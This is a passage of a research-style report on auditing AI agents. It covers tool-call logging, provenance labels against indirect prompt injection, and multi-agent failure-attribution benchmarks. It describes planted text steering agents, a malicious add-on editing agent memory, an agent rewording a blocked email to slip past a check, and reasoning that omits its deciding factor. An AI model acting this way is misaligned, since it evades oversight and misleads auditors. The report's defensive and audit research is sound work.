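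The main doubt is whether written reasoning shows what drove an action. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. These models are now old and were answering exam questions rather than running as agents, so the rates may be quite different today. But the experiment shows that reasoning can look complete and still leave out the deciding factor. A model's citations can mislead in the same way.

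An agent's recorded reasoning can give an auditor grounds for suspicion, but it is weaker evidence that nothing was wrong. If an agent attached a customer record to a message to a supplier and wrote "the supplier doesn't need this, but I'll attach it anyway", the auditor has a strong lead. If its reasoning never mentions the record, the agent may still have attached it deliberately. An auditor should not treat reasoning as proof of why the agent acted, and still needs a log of tool calls to establish what it did.

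Recording reasoning can also be difficult. Some providers return only a summary of it, and Wang notes that OpenTelemetry's records for planning do not expose a model's private reasoning.

The exact text the agent retrieved is probably the most valuable addition to a log of actions. Investigators can't log that text's influence during the run, so they have to estimate it afterwards with removal tests, which require the exact text.

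The company should also include a broad range of actions in its list of what to record. Nian and colleagues describe a scan of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. The scan found an add-on that told the agent to edit MEMORY.md, a file that influences how the agent behaves in later sessions. A company that logged only emails, payments and database queries would have no record of that edit.

On balance, the best default is to record every call that changes something or reads sensitive data, along with the text the agent retrieved. The model's reasoning is worth keeping where available, but separately, with tighter access and a label identifying it as the model's own account.

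### When one call does many things

A tool call is a good unit of tracing only if each call does one thing. Many agents can write a short program and run it, which may be quicker than making dozens of calls. Suppose the returns agent writes a script that queries the customer database, builds a table, adds it to the report and emails the result to the supplier. The log would contain one entry, "run script", marked as successful.

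When one tool call runs a script that makes a query and sends an email, the log's coverage depends on what the auditor counts as an action. If the script is one action, coverage is perfect. If the query and the email count separately, an entry with only the tool's name and the time covers neither. Recording the arguments helps, because they include the text of the script. But the same script can do different things on different days. A line that emails everyone on a list might send one email or 4,000, and the text of the script doesn't show how many.

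The problem is worse if the script comes from somewhere else. The OpenClaw scan also found an add-on with a command that downloads a program and runs it immediately. The only argument logged would be the command, which contains a web address whose owner could change the program at any time. Nian and colleagues point out that such code runs outside any protected record, and that nobody could trace its actions back through the add-on. A program like Aegis would see the command before it ran, but not what the downloaded code did afterward.

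The company can reduce the problem by running scripts in a closed environment that can reach the database and the mail server only through the intercepting program, and by blocking downloads or saving a copy of each one. Each query and email would then have its own entry, with the script as its parent. If the agent also has its own database account rather than a shared one, the database log provides a second record of which customers the script looked up.

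## Following data from a source to an action

Complete entries for every tool call would show that the agent queried the customer database and later emailed one customer's record to the supplier, but not why it included the record. Before sending the email, the agent had read the employee's request, the database results and a folder of files, and any of that text could have led it to include the record. The agent might have made a mistake, or someone outside the company might have planted text in one of the files to steer it, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. To tell these apart, an investigator has to work out which of these texts led the agent to send the record.

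### Dependence explosion

People who investigate computer break-ins met this problem before language models existed. An operating system can log every file a program reads or writes and every network connection it opens. If a program reads something and later writes a file, the file may depend on what the program read. But a browser that has been open all day has read from hundreds of connections, so any file it saves seems to depend on all of them, a problem security researchers call dependence explosion.

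*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a user who keeps an email program and a browser open and, over 29 minutes, views 14 emails and visits 11 websites. One email is a phishing message whose link leads the browser to download a malicious program. An administrator who finds the program can use the standard log to trace it to the browser, but any of the browser's 225 connections could have been the source. The log also doesn't show which of the 14 emails contained the link. The full graph of possible dependencies has 354 edges.

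The BEEP system splits a program's execution into smaller units. Long-running programs mostly run in a loop that waits for an event, such as a click or a new message, handles it and waits again. BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a unit. It also logs when one unit leaves data in memory for another, for example when the part of the browser that loads a page passes a download to the part that writes files. In the phishing case, BEEP cut the graph from 354 links to 23 and identified the right email.

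The approach seems to apply widely, since all 94 long-running programs that Lee and colleagues examined had such loops. For 100 random files from a day of ordinary use, the average graph shrank from 786 links to 67. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4% and made the logs about 12% larger.

Splitting the run in the wrong places can remove the links needed to trace an action to its source. An older method started a new segment at each network read, which reduced the phishing graph to 145 links. But the browser had read the page in one thread and written the file in another, so the method also removed the link that led back to the email. Units that are too small can also make the graph hard to read. *MPI*, a later system, splits execution by high-level task because event-loop units often produced redundant, low-level graphs. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs*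 (2020), a survey, concludes that only finer data collection fundamentally solves the problem, and that better analysis of coarse logs can only reduce it.

Agents are a harder case than browsers. An agent's context, the text the model receives each time it chooses a next step, usually contains everything the agent has read, and the model can draw on any of it. A company could create units by starting a fresh context for each email, but then the agent couldn't tell that two emails were about the same order.

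### How source labels spread

A company can attach a source label to each piece of data when the agent reads it, instead of reconstructing dependencies afterwards. The label records where the data came from and whether that origin is trusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label can list who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it.

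Suppose the returns team and the supplier may both read the report, but only the returns team may read customer records. An email that contains both then has the readers

$$\{\text{returns team}, \text{supplier}\} \cap \{\text{returns team}\} = \{\text{returns team}\}$$

A rule that every recipient must be on this list would have blocked the email to the supplier, whether planted text or the agent's own mistake caused it. But the totals in the report also come from customer records, so the rule would block those too. To share them, the company would have to decide that totals over many customers are safe to release.

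Labels can spread until they cover nearly everything, and how fast they spread depends on the unit they are attached to. Suppose an employee asks the agent to look up the order number in each of twenty emails about returns, nineteen from colleagues and one from an unknown outside address. The agent reads all twenty emails and then makes twenty look-ups.

| Unit that has a label | Look-ups flagged as untrusted | False alarms |
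|---|---|---|
| The whole context | 20 | 19 |
| Each email | 20, or 1 if software can tell which email each call used | 19 or 0 |
| Each value passed to a tool | 1 | 0 |

With one label for the whole context, everything the agent does after reading the outside email counts as untrusted. If the agent had handled the emails one at a time and the outside one had come twelfth, the last nine look-ups would count as untrusted.

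Labelling each email separately does not help on its own. The model had all twenty emails in its context when it wrote each call, so cautious software has to treat each call as depending on all of them. A value label avoids this by following the order number from the outside email into the look-up.

FIDES keeps labels attached to values by hiding some of the data from the model that plans the work:

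1. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context has, the software stores the data and shows the model only a variable name.
2. The model can use that name as an argument in a later call. Just before the call, the software replaces the name with the stored value and its label.
3. If someone has to read the hidden text, for example to find an order number, a second model with no access to tools does so. Its answer goes into another labelled variable.
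4. The software checks the labels against the company's rules and blocks any call that breaks them.

The planning model would therefore see nineteen emails in full and, in place of the outside email's text, only a variable name.

CaMeL, another system from 2025, separates the plan from the data. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL writes plans in a restricted form of Python and checks where the data in each tool call came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes this separation as isolating control flow (the order of the steps) from data flow. Text in an email can supply a value to a step in the plan, but it can't add a step.

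### When an email changes which tool the agent uses

Suppose the employee also tells the agent to stop shipments of product 40 if any email reports that its packaging is unsafe, and only the outside email does. The agent calls the shipping tool with the argument "product 40", which is labeled "trusted" because it came from the employee. Yet the agent made the call because of the outside email. Labels on arguments alone would miss the email's influence, while a label on the whole context would flag it.

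FIDES partly solves the problem by giving the choice of tool its own label. If the planning model read the outside email directly, the choice is labeled untrusted, and a rule for important actions can block the call. The planning model can also send the second model a yes-or-no question and receive only the answer. Costa and colleagues suggest that a rule might accept such an answer even when it comes from untrusted text, because it carries at most one bit of information. An outsider could then trigger the stop but couldn't choose which product it applied to.

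Their formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers confidential data that flows directly into a call, but not what an observer could infer from which calls the agent makes. Closing that gap would practically ban an agent from taking publicly visible actions once it has read something confidential, which they consider too restrictive. In CaMeL, if a plan contains the instruction "if an email reports a problem, stop shipments", the email would still determine whether shipments stop.

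An auditor needs the record of a tool call to show the source of each argument and what the model had read when it chose the tool.

### What labels cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. They compared it with a basic agent that has one label for its whole context. These are the shares of tasks that each completed with OpenAI's GPT-4o when nobody was attacking:

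| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic agent, one label for the context | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, labels on values | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Checking a single label cut the average share of tasks completed across the four settings from 84% to 42%. Using labels on values instead raised this to 50%. Both kinds of label stopped every attack that would have broken the rules, while 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent without checks.

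Travel is the exception. The single label did little harm there because the rules allowed many travel tools to run on untrusted data, while GPT-4o often misused FIDES's variables. With o1, a stronger model from the same period, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o, and its average lead over the single label grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Today's models are much more capable, so value labels may well interfere less with tasks now.

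The test also made labelling easier than it would be in a company. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has to decide which sources to trust without knowing where an attack will come from.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, argue that labelling each argument is useful only if the rules also depend on what the argument does. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a manager, the page may determine the body of the email but must not determine the recipient. Their system, PACT, gives each argument a role, such as "target", "command" or "content", and sets a separate trust requirement for each role.

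In a controlled test, Fan and colleagues gave PACT the true origin of every value. PACT blocked all the attacks at every level of detail. It allowed 8.3% of legitimate tasks when it treated each call as a single unit, 58.3% with one trust threshold for all of a tool's arguments, and 100% with a rule for each argument's role. When the researchers stopped it from tracking origins across steps, it blocked only 80% of attacks, because untrusted text could pass through an intermediate call and lose its label.

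In real use, the software has to work out each argument's origin and role itself. On 20 real tools, it identified the origin correctly 77.4% of the time and the role 87.1%. If the errors are independent, both are right for only about two-thirds of arguments. PACT chooses the stricter label when it is unsure, which is safer but blocks more legitimate work.

Fan and colleagues also ran CaMeL and FIDES on AgentDojo. With the three strongest models they tested, CaMeL completed 29% to 31% of tasks, PACT 38% to 46%, and an agent with no defence 46% to 60%. CaMeL and PACT stopped every attack, but this is weak evidence for comparing their safety, because there were only 27 attacks and the undefended agent resisted 26 of them with two of those models.

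Fan and colleagues' results for FIDES are hard to reconcile with the original ones. In their tests, some attacks got past FIDES with all five models. They also describe FIDES as making one decision per call, but Costa and colleagues' design labels each argument separately and uses the same example of a trusted recipient and an untrusted message. Fan and colleagues may have tested a coarser version, so their figures are weak evidence against the original design.

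### Estimating which inputs a call used

A company with only per-message labels could narrow them by estimating which messages influenced each call. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "label creep" for labels that spread to data the output never used, and tries to remove those labels using the model's attention weights.

Xu and colleagues proved that a small change to an input can affect a standard model's output only through the model's attention to that input. But a model can attend heavily to a passage without using it, and can be influenced by a passage it barely attends to. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. It then sets its threshold so that it misses, on average, at most a chosen share of the real dependencies. This works only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

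Sightline handles duplicated text well, unlike removal tests. When the same content appeared more than once, its AUROC was at least 0.99, compared with 0.54 to 0.69 for removing one input at a time.

In a test on 120 tool-call steps from AgentDojo, Sightline removed 50% of label creep, while the best competing method removed 38%. Sightline missed 3.9% of real dependencies, within the 5% limit. A rule that blocked important calls with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 attack calls, but 34 are too few to show that the method rarely fails. The agent ran on an 8-billion-parameter model.

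Sightline may also be useful to a company that rents its model. An open model can read the recorded prompt and output and estimate which inputs the rented model used. Xu and colleagues tried this with four open models, treating each in turn as closed. Accuracy was within about four percentage points of what the "closed" model achieved reading its own calls. They haven't shown that a small open model can do the same for the largest commercial models.

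A missed dependency could lead an investigator to rule out the text that was responsible. It would be safer to keep all the original labels and use the estimates only to decide which texts to read first.

### Rebuilding dependencies from ordinary logs

Most companies will have no source labels when something goes wrong, only a list of calls in order of time. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, point out that this order can mislead, because a call may reuse a result from many steps earlier and have nothing to do with the call just before it. Their prototype turns such a log into a graph that links each call to the earlier results it seems to have used. It works in three stages:

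1. It looks for exact matches, such as a file name, web address or identifier that appears in one call's result and in a later call's arguments.
2. It looks for weaker signs, such as shared values, search terms or column names, and stores these as possible links.
3. It asks a language model to refine the graph, and rejects any change that refers to a missing entry or makes a result depend on a later call.

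The graph keeps the three kinds of link separate, so an auditor can see which ones rest on an exact match and which on a model's judgement. In the supplier's case, the customer's order numbers would probably match exactly in the database result and the email. The packaging claim would be harder to trace, because a figure the agent calculated from two totals in the memo may share no distinctive string with the memo.

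Even an exact match shows only that a value appeared earlier. If two files contain the same order number, you can't tell from the log which one the agent took it from. If an email affected only the choice of tool, there may be no matching text. The method also requires the arguments and results of each call, which OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out.

Nobody yet knows how accurate these graphs are. Testing them requires runs whose true dependencies are known, and Wu and colleagues say no such benchmark exists for their purpose. They have marked 234 dependencies by hand in ten runs and call the first results promising, but they give no error rates. For now, a link in such a graph shows a possible dependency that an investigator still has to check.

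*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports error rates for a related task, deciding whether text from a given source influenced a given action in a recorded run. Its system, NeuroTaint, tracks meaning as well as exact wording. On TaintBench, a set of runs labelled for this task, it had an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.52 for FIDES. On two existing security benchmarks, it did about as well as FIDES or slightly better. Its misses were mainly cases where only the meaning carried over or where the influence crossed from one session to another. Its false alarms came mainly from runs where the source and the action only shared a topic, or where the model already knew the information.

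Recording the links during the run is more reliable. For each argument, *Agent-Sentry* (2026) stores the earlier calls or the user's request that supplied its value. If it can't match a source to an entry in the log, it treats the source as hostile. It also counts how many untrusted sources in a row a value passed through. If an outside email gives the address of a web page, and the page supplies a recipient for a message, the count is two, which *Agent-Sentry* treats as a sign of an attack. An investigator can follow the same links back from the recipient to the page and then to the email.

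## Finding the cause of a failure within a whole episode

An investigator who traces one value back through a log sees only the calls that handled it. Other parts of the run can matter just as much, such as an attempt that a safeguard blocked or an approval given for something else.

### A blocked email and its second version

In the example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks the agent's first email, and a person then approves a reworded version. The check may have blocked the first email because it contained a home address. If the second email leaves the address out, the safeguard worked, but if it spells the address in a way the check doesn't recognise, the agent got around the safeguard. To tell which happened, an auditor needs both texts and the reason for the block. It also matters whether the approver knew about the earlier version.

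Nian and colleagues measure this kind of completeness with lifecycle phase coverage, the share of a run's phases that the log covers. Suppose the phases are the query, the first attempt, the block, the rewording, the approval and the sending. A log with only the query and the final email covers two of the six, or 33%. A companion measure, gap burden, is how much of the run the log misses. Here that is four phases, if all phases count equally.

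The calculation requires knowing which phases took place. An auditor with only this log wouldn't know about the other four, so the log would seem complete. Nian and colleagues call this an open problem and suggest that systems may need to log the start and end of each phase. Numbering the attempts is an easy partial remedy, because an auditor who sees an email logged as attempt 2 can tell that attempt 1 is missing. Aegis, the program that intercepts tool calls, also helps by recording blocked, pending and approved calls as separate states.

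An approval can also be genuine but apply to a different message from the one the agent sent. If the agent adds the customer's record after the employee approves the report, the change shows up only when someone compares the hash of the approved message with the hash of the sent one.

### Permitted calls that break a rule together

Some violations involve no faulty call. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a model that queries a patient list and a medication database. Each query is allowed, but together they reveal who takes which drug. In an example from *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent has to transfer \$2,000 under a limit of \$1,000 per transaction, and makes two transfers of \$1,000. A check on each call would pass both. A rule against splitting payments has to limit the total over a chosen period, since an agent could also make the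 second transfer in another episode.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes a case in which a company's policy is to escalate any account with three or more material exceptions. Several components each remove one exception on their own judgement, so the program that decides on escalation reads a number below three and does not escalate the account. That program worked correctly, and every component stayed within its authority. An auditor can find the violation only by counting the exceptions in the original evidence and comparing that count with the number the program read.

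Checking each call separately and flagging an episode if any call fails can miss failures caused by a combination of calls that each pass. False alarms on single calls also add up. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes a test in which runs averaged about 15 calls. At that length, a checker that wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls would flag about 14% of harmless episodes if its errors are independent.

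### Which error was decisive?

Often the company already knows that a run failed and needs to find the agent and step responsible, a task researchers call failure attribution. Suppose several agents had shared the work on the supplier's report, and the log shows this:

- At step 4, the planning agent asks for "a few example returns" and doesn't say to leave out personal details.
- At step 6, the database agent supplies full customer records.
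- At step 13, the writing agent pastes one record below the report.
- At step 15, the checking agent, whose job is to catch personal data, passes the email.

Correcting any one of these steps would probably have prevented the disclosure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction turns failure into success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run after someone corrects agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$. The mistake is decisive if

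$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest, which here is the planning agent's at step 4.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching an error, the run can still recover until that agent misses it. This definition makes step 15 the decisive step and the checking agent responsible. Two careful investigators could therefore blame different agents for the same failure, so they should state which definition they use.

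Neither definition works perfectly if taken literally. Zhang and colleagues assume that the steps after the correction are also made correct, so fixing even a harmless early mistake would rescue the run. Chen and colleagues formally require every possible continuation to fail, but a language model's choices are partly random, so a lucky recovery is nearly always possible until the end. In practice, both definitions rely on people's judgement of what would have happened.

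A failure may also have no single decisive error. If the agents disclosed two customers' records through unrelated mistakes, correcting only one would still leave the other disclosure. *DCFA* (2026) handles such cases by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption that a failure has a single cause. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had led to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. Some disagreements came from different ideas of a sensible plan. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept writing code.

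These figures probably overstate the disagreement about the main cause, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked. When Chen and colleagues asked annotators for one agent and one step, their initial agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Experts often agree on one main cause, but not reliably enough to assume that there is only one. Ranking steps by how many people chose each, as In and colleagues propose, shows that uncertainty.

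### The gap between naming the agent and naming the step

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems answering questions that required research, such as searching the web or reading files. Of these, 126 are runs of at most ten steps by teams of agents that software assembled. The other 58 are runs of 5 to 130 steps by Magentic-One, a system designed by hand. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and decisive step in each run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed.

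The researchers then had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, read the logs in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the error. These are the average scores, with short and long logs weighted equally and near misses not counted.

| Way of reading | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
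| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

No single method achieved both the 53.5% and the 14.2% that the paper's summary attributes to "the best method". Reading the whole log was the best method for identifying the agent, but it was worse than guessing at identifying the step.

Naming the agent responsible for a failure requires comparing what several agents did, which is easier with the whole run in view. A model that stops at the first apparent mistake misses any worse mistake by a later agent. Finding the step is more like looking for one entry in a long text, which language models often did badly. Reading in order keeps the model focused on one entry at a time, and probably also suits a benchmark whose answer is the earliest decisive error. Naming the agent is easier than finding the step with either approach, since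 a run of 29 steps might involve only five agents, and a model that picks the wrong step can still name the right agent.

The two approaches work better together. For the long logs, Zhang and colleagues had the model read the whole log to choose an agent, then go through only that agent's steps in order. This raised exact step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3%, though it used 70% more tokens than reading every step in order.

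Errors in diagnosing single runs can also matter less when the results are combined across many runs. In the long logs, all three ways of reading correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. A team could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, even though it couldn't trust the verdict on any particular run.

### What fuller logs add

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it had read. Chen and colleagues judge that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases. For example, if the writing agent includes a customer's record, its output doesn't show whether an earlier agent told it to.

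Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems, with each step's full input as well as its output. It also has metadata, such as the agents' settings and the design of the system. They tested an AI agent that searched the log for evidence, and then removed parts of the log:

| What the log contains | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
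| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report a 76% relative improvement in finding the step that caused the failure, which is a gain of 13 percentage points over using outputs alone. Inputs helped more than metadata in finding the step, but OpenTelemetry leaves them out by default. Letting the diagnosing agent rerun parts of the failed run to test possible causes raised accuracy in identifying the exact step to 33.3%, but accuracy in identifying the responsible agent rose only from 65.9% to 66.7%.

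On these logs, the model found the exact step in 28% of runs when it read everything at once, compared with 17% when it read one step at a time in order. Chen and colleagues suggest that reading step by step did worse because their runs have more steps than those in Who&When, so the text that accumulates by the later steps is too long for the model to use well. The best way to read a log may therefore depend partly on its length.

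Early errors are especially easy to miss. In the Magentic-One runs, accuracy was 52% when the decisive step was in the last third and 8% when it was in the first third. A bad plan may look reasonable until something fails much later. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that blaming the last visible error confuses where a failure was detected with what caused it, and advises naming the first upstream failure supported by evidence in the log.

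### Results from 2026

Newer methods have improved on the original results. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained *StepFinder*, a small model, on about 4,200 artificial failures to give every step an error score. StepFinder takes 0.61 seconds per short log, compared with 2.92 for the fastest method that uses a large language model. It also adds a fixed bias toward early steps, because errors often start there. That may help on average, but in an inquiry it would count against an agent merely for acting early.

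*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that starts where the failure becomes visible and traces the information backwards. It separates the step that introduced an error from steps that only passed it on, and looks for loops in which agents keep repeating something that doesn't work. A language model then judges, without rerunning anything, which of up to four candidate steps would have made the run succeed if corrected.

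*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses a graph of how steps depend on each other. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked several recent models to name the step that caused the failure. The scores below exclude near misses. Where there are two figures, the first is for short logs and the second for long logs.

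| Method | Benchmark | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFinder, by Zhu and colleagues | Who&When | Not reported | 29.6% / 23.0% |
| EMFA, by Liao and colleagues | Who&When | 66.7% / 74.1% | 50.0% / 32.8% |
| Best recent model for each score, tested by Zheng and colleagues | Who&When | 66.7% / 82.1% | 52.4% / 39.3% |
| DeFA, by Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all logs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
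| DeFA, by Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The gap in accuracy between identifying the responsible agent and identifying the exact step has narrowed, but it remains large on long logs. Small differences between models on these logs mean little, because the percentages Zheng and colleagues report are based on only 28 of them. Claude Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in identifying the exact step, 39.3% to 35.7%, is a difference of one log.

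The much higher scores on Who&When Pro mainly reflect an easier test. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers created the benchmark's 12,326 failures by planting one error in each successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed because of it. This makes the right answer much more certain but leaves out failures with several natural causes. When the same model simply read the whole log, it found the exact step in 69.7% of the Pro runs that Deng and colleagues used and in 17.9% of the original Who&When runs.

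Zheng and colleagues also found that models may hold more information about a failure than their answers show. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify the failing step. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe was right on 47.6% of short logs, while the model's best score when asked was 14.3%. They call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap". But the probe learned from logs with known answers and could have picked up general patterns, such as which positions or agents tend to fail, so the result doesn't establish that the model had worked out the cause of a particular failure.

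### How much difference near misses make

Some studies also accept an answer within a few steps of the right one, which makes the methods' scores much more similar. The first two columns of scores below come from Deng and colleagues, who ran both methods with GLM-5.2 on all 184 Who&When logs. The last two columns show the chance that a random guess would be accepted in logs of 9 and 29 steps, roughly the average lengths of the short and long logs, if the error were equally likely to be at any step.

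| Accepted answer | Whole log at once | DeFA | Guess, 9 steps | Guess, 29 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact step | 17.9% | 52.7% | 11% | 3% |
| Within one step | 46.7% | 57.1% | 31% | 10% |
| Within three steps | 68.5% | 71.7% | 63% | 23% |

DeFA finds the exact step almost three times as often, but its lead shrinks to three percentage points when answers within three steps of the right one count as correct. That range can include seven steps, which is about a quarter of a 29-step log but can be most of a nine-step log. A score that counts near misses is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the logs are.

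When the model read the whole log, 29% of its answers were exactly one step off. It may have found the right moment but miscounted, or confused an instruction with the reply to it. Asking the model to quote the step as well as give its number would help an investigator catch these mistakes.

A short list of candidate steps can be more useful than a range. StepFinder's top three steps included the right one in 58% to 65% of short logs and 30% to 35% of long ones, depending on how the researchers tuned it. The three steps can be far apart, so a list suits failures where one agent made a mistake early and another missed it much later.

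### When to name an agent, a range or a step

The precision an investigator needs depends on what happens if the answer is wrong. A repair team that looks at the wrong step loses some time, but a disciplinary inquiry that makes the same mistake could punish the wrong person.

| Finding | What a repair team can do | What a disciplinary inquiry can do |
|---|---|---|
| An agent | Count failures per agent and improve the worst one first | Find out who configured and supervised it, and preserve their records |
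| A range of steps | Read those entries and add checks around them | Ask people about approvals and instructions in that range |
| A single step | Correct it, rerun the task and keep the case as a test | Treat it as a finding only if other evidence confirms it |

At 72.3% accuracy, DeFA would identify the wrong agent in more than one in four failures. Even a correct answer identifies only a piece of software, and the person who gave it excessive access may not appear in the log.

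Reporting a single step is reasonable if the log includes what the agent read and either shows a clear breach of a rule at that step or allows a convincing rerun. One successful rerun is not enough, because agents behave differently each time. Suppose the company repeats the run from step 4 with outgoing email switched off. If the customer's record appears in 17 of 20 runs with the original instruction and one of 20 with a corrected instruction, the instruction clearly mattered. If it appears in only three of 20 with the original, a single clean run after the correction would be almost no evidence that the instruction mattered.

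Without that evidence, the report should give a range of steps if the plausible ones are close together, or name only the agent if they are scattered but all belong to one agent. If they are scattered across several agents, the report should list each step separately. The benchmarks can't provide a universal cut-off, partly because they mostly test wrong answers and failed coding tasks rather than disclosures of private data. A disclosed record is easier to trace in one respect, because the investigator can start from the exact text in the email.

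For the four-agent version of the supplier's email, a range from step 4 to step 15 would include many steps unrelated to the disclosure. The report should instead list steps 4, 6, 13 and 15, with what each agent did wrong. The repair team could then fix both the vague instruction and the failed check without deciding which was the real cause.

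## Identifying an agent when its logs are missing

The methods for finding the cause of a failure all start from a log, but sometimes there is none. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, describes an output that loses every detail of the run behind it when someone forwards it to a ticketing system, and systems that span several vendors, each holding only part of the trace. A company might also have deleted its old logs, or removed the agents' names to protect privacy.

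The party that holds the logs may also have a reason to change them. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a reseller that licenses a developer's agent and passes it off as its own. The reseller stores the logs to bill customers, so it can edit them before anyone else sees them. Signing the logs doesn't solve this, because the reseller can remove the developer's signature.

When an agent's logs are missing, an investigator may have only the text the agents wrote, or a list of actions from another source, such as the mail server. Either can carry a watermark that identifies the agent, but only if the developer added it before the run.

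### A separate key for each agent's text

Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, present Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), a method from March 2026 for text that several agents wrote together. It works in four steps:

1. Each agent has its own secret key, which slightly shifts the model's token probabilities in a pattern unique to that agent. An auditor holds a registry of the keys.
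2. The auditor scores each token of the finished text against every key and averages the scores over windows of 64 tokens.
3. For each window, the auditor calculates how far the best-matching agent is ahead of the runner-up. A lasting change in that lead suggests that a new agent has started writing.
4. The auditor assigns each segment between two such changes to the agent whose key fits it best.

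Companies that run different agents only have to give the auditor their keys, not their logs or models.

A window of 64 tokens would be too short for many watermark tests, but this task is easier because the auditor only has to choose among a few known agents rather than show that the text is watermarked. Adding the keys of eight agents that had written nothing lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

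Choosing a window size means balancing the risk of fragmenting an agent's text against the risk of diluting it with text from other agents. In a test with four agents, accuracy was about 81% with 16-token windows and 86% with 64-token windows. With 256-token windows, which often cover several agents' text, it was 77% in one run and 64% in another.

As described, IET assigns every segment to a registered agent, so it would presumably attribute a paragraph typed by an employee to whichever agent's key fit best. An auditor should therefore also run an ordinary watermark test on any segment that matters.

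### What the accuracy figures measure

The main test used groups of four, five or six agents in three arrangements. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, the agents communicate through a central one, and in a tree, they branch out from one at the top. There were 484 conversations for each combination of group size and arrangement, and the auditor had to work out from the text alone which agent wrote what.

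| Measure | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Token accuracy | 0.818–0.867 | The share of tokens assigned to the right agent |
| Segment overlap | 0.814–0.843 | The tokens that the true and recovered segments share, divided by all the tokens in either |
| Order similarity | 0.912–0.949 | How well the recovered sequence of agents matches the true one |

For example, if an agent wrote 100 tokens and the auditor assigned it 100, 90 of them correctly, the overlap would be 90/110, or 0.82. The arrangement of the agents made little difference.

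Most of this accuracy comes from giving each agent its own key rather than from IET's watermark. When Nian and colleagues gave each agent its own key with two older watermarks, including the green-list method, the better of the two was only 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points less accurate than IET's. A method that used no watermark and compared the text with a typical profile of each agent still reached 73% to 77%.

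IET's main test measured token accuracy with agents' names already withheld. The figures of 21.5% to 24.5% after names were removed come from a second test, so they don't show that token accuracy collapses without names. In that test, a small language model used logs from the Who&When benchmark to identify which agent had caused a failure. With the original names, it was right 35% to 54% of the time, depending on how it read the log. Without names, it was right at most 4% of the time because it had no names to give. IET's reconstructed names raised this to between 21.5% and 24.5%.

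That result is weak, because random guessing found the right agent 20.6% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' original study of the benchmark, averaged over short and long logs. So the improvement may come largely from giving the model a list of names to choose from. IET can be fairly good at identifying who wrote a passage without being much help in finding who caused a failure.

### What the text cannot show

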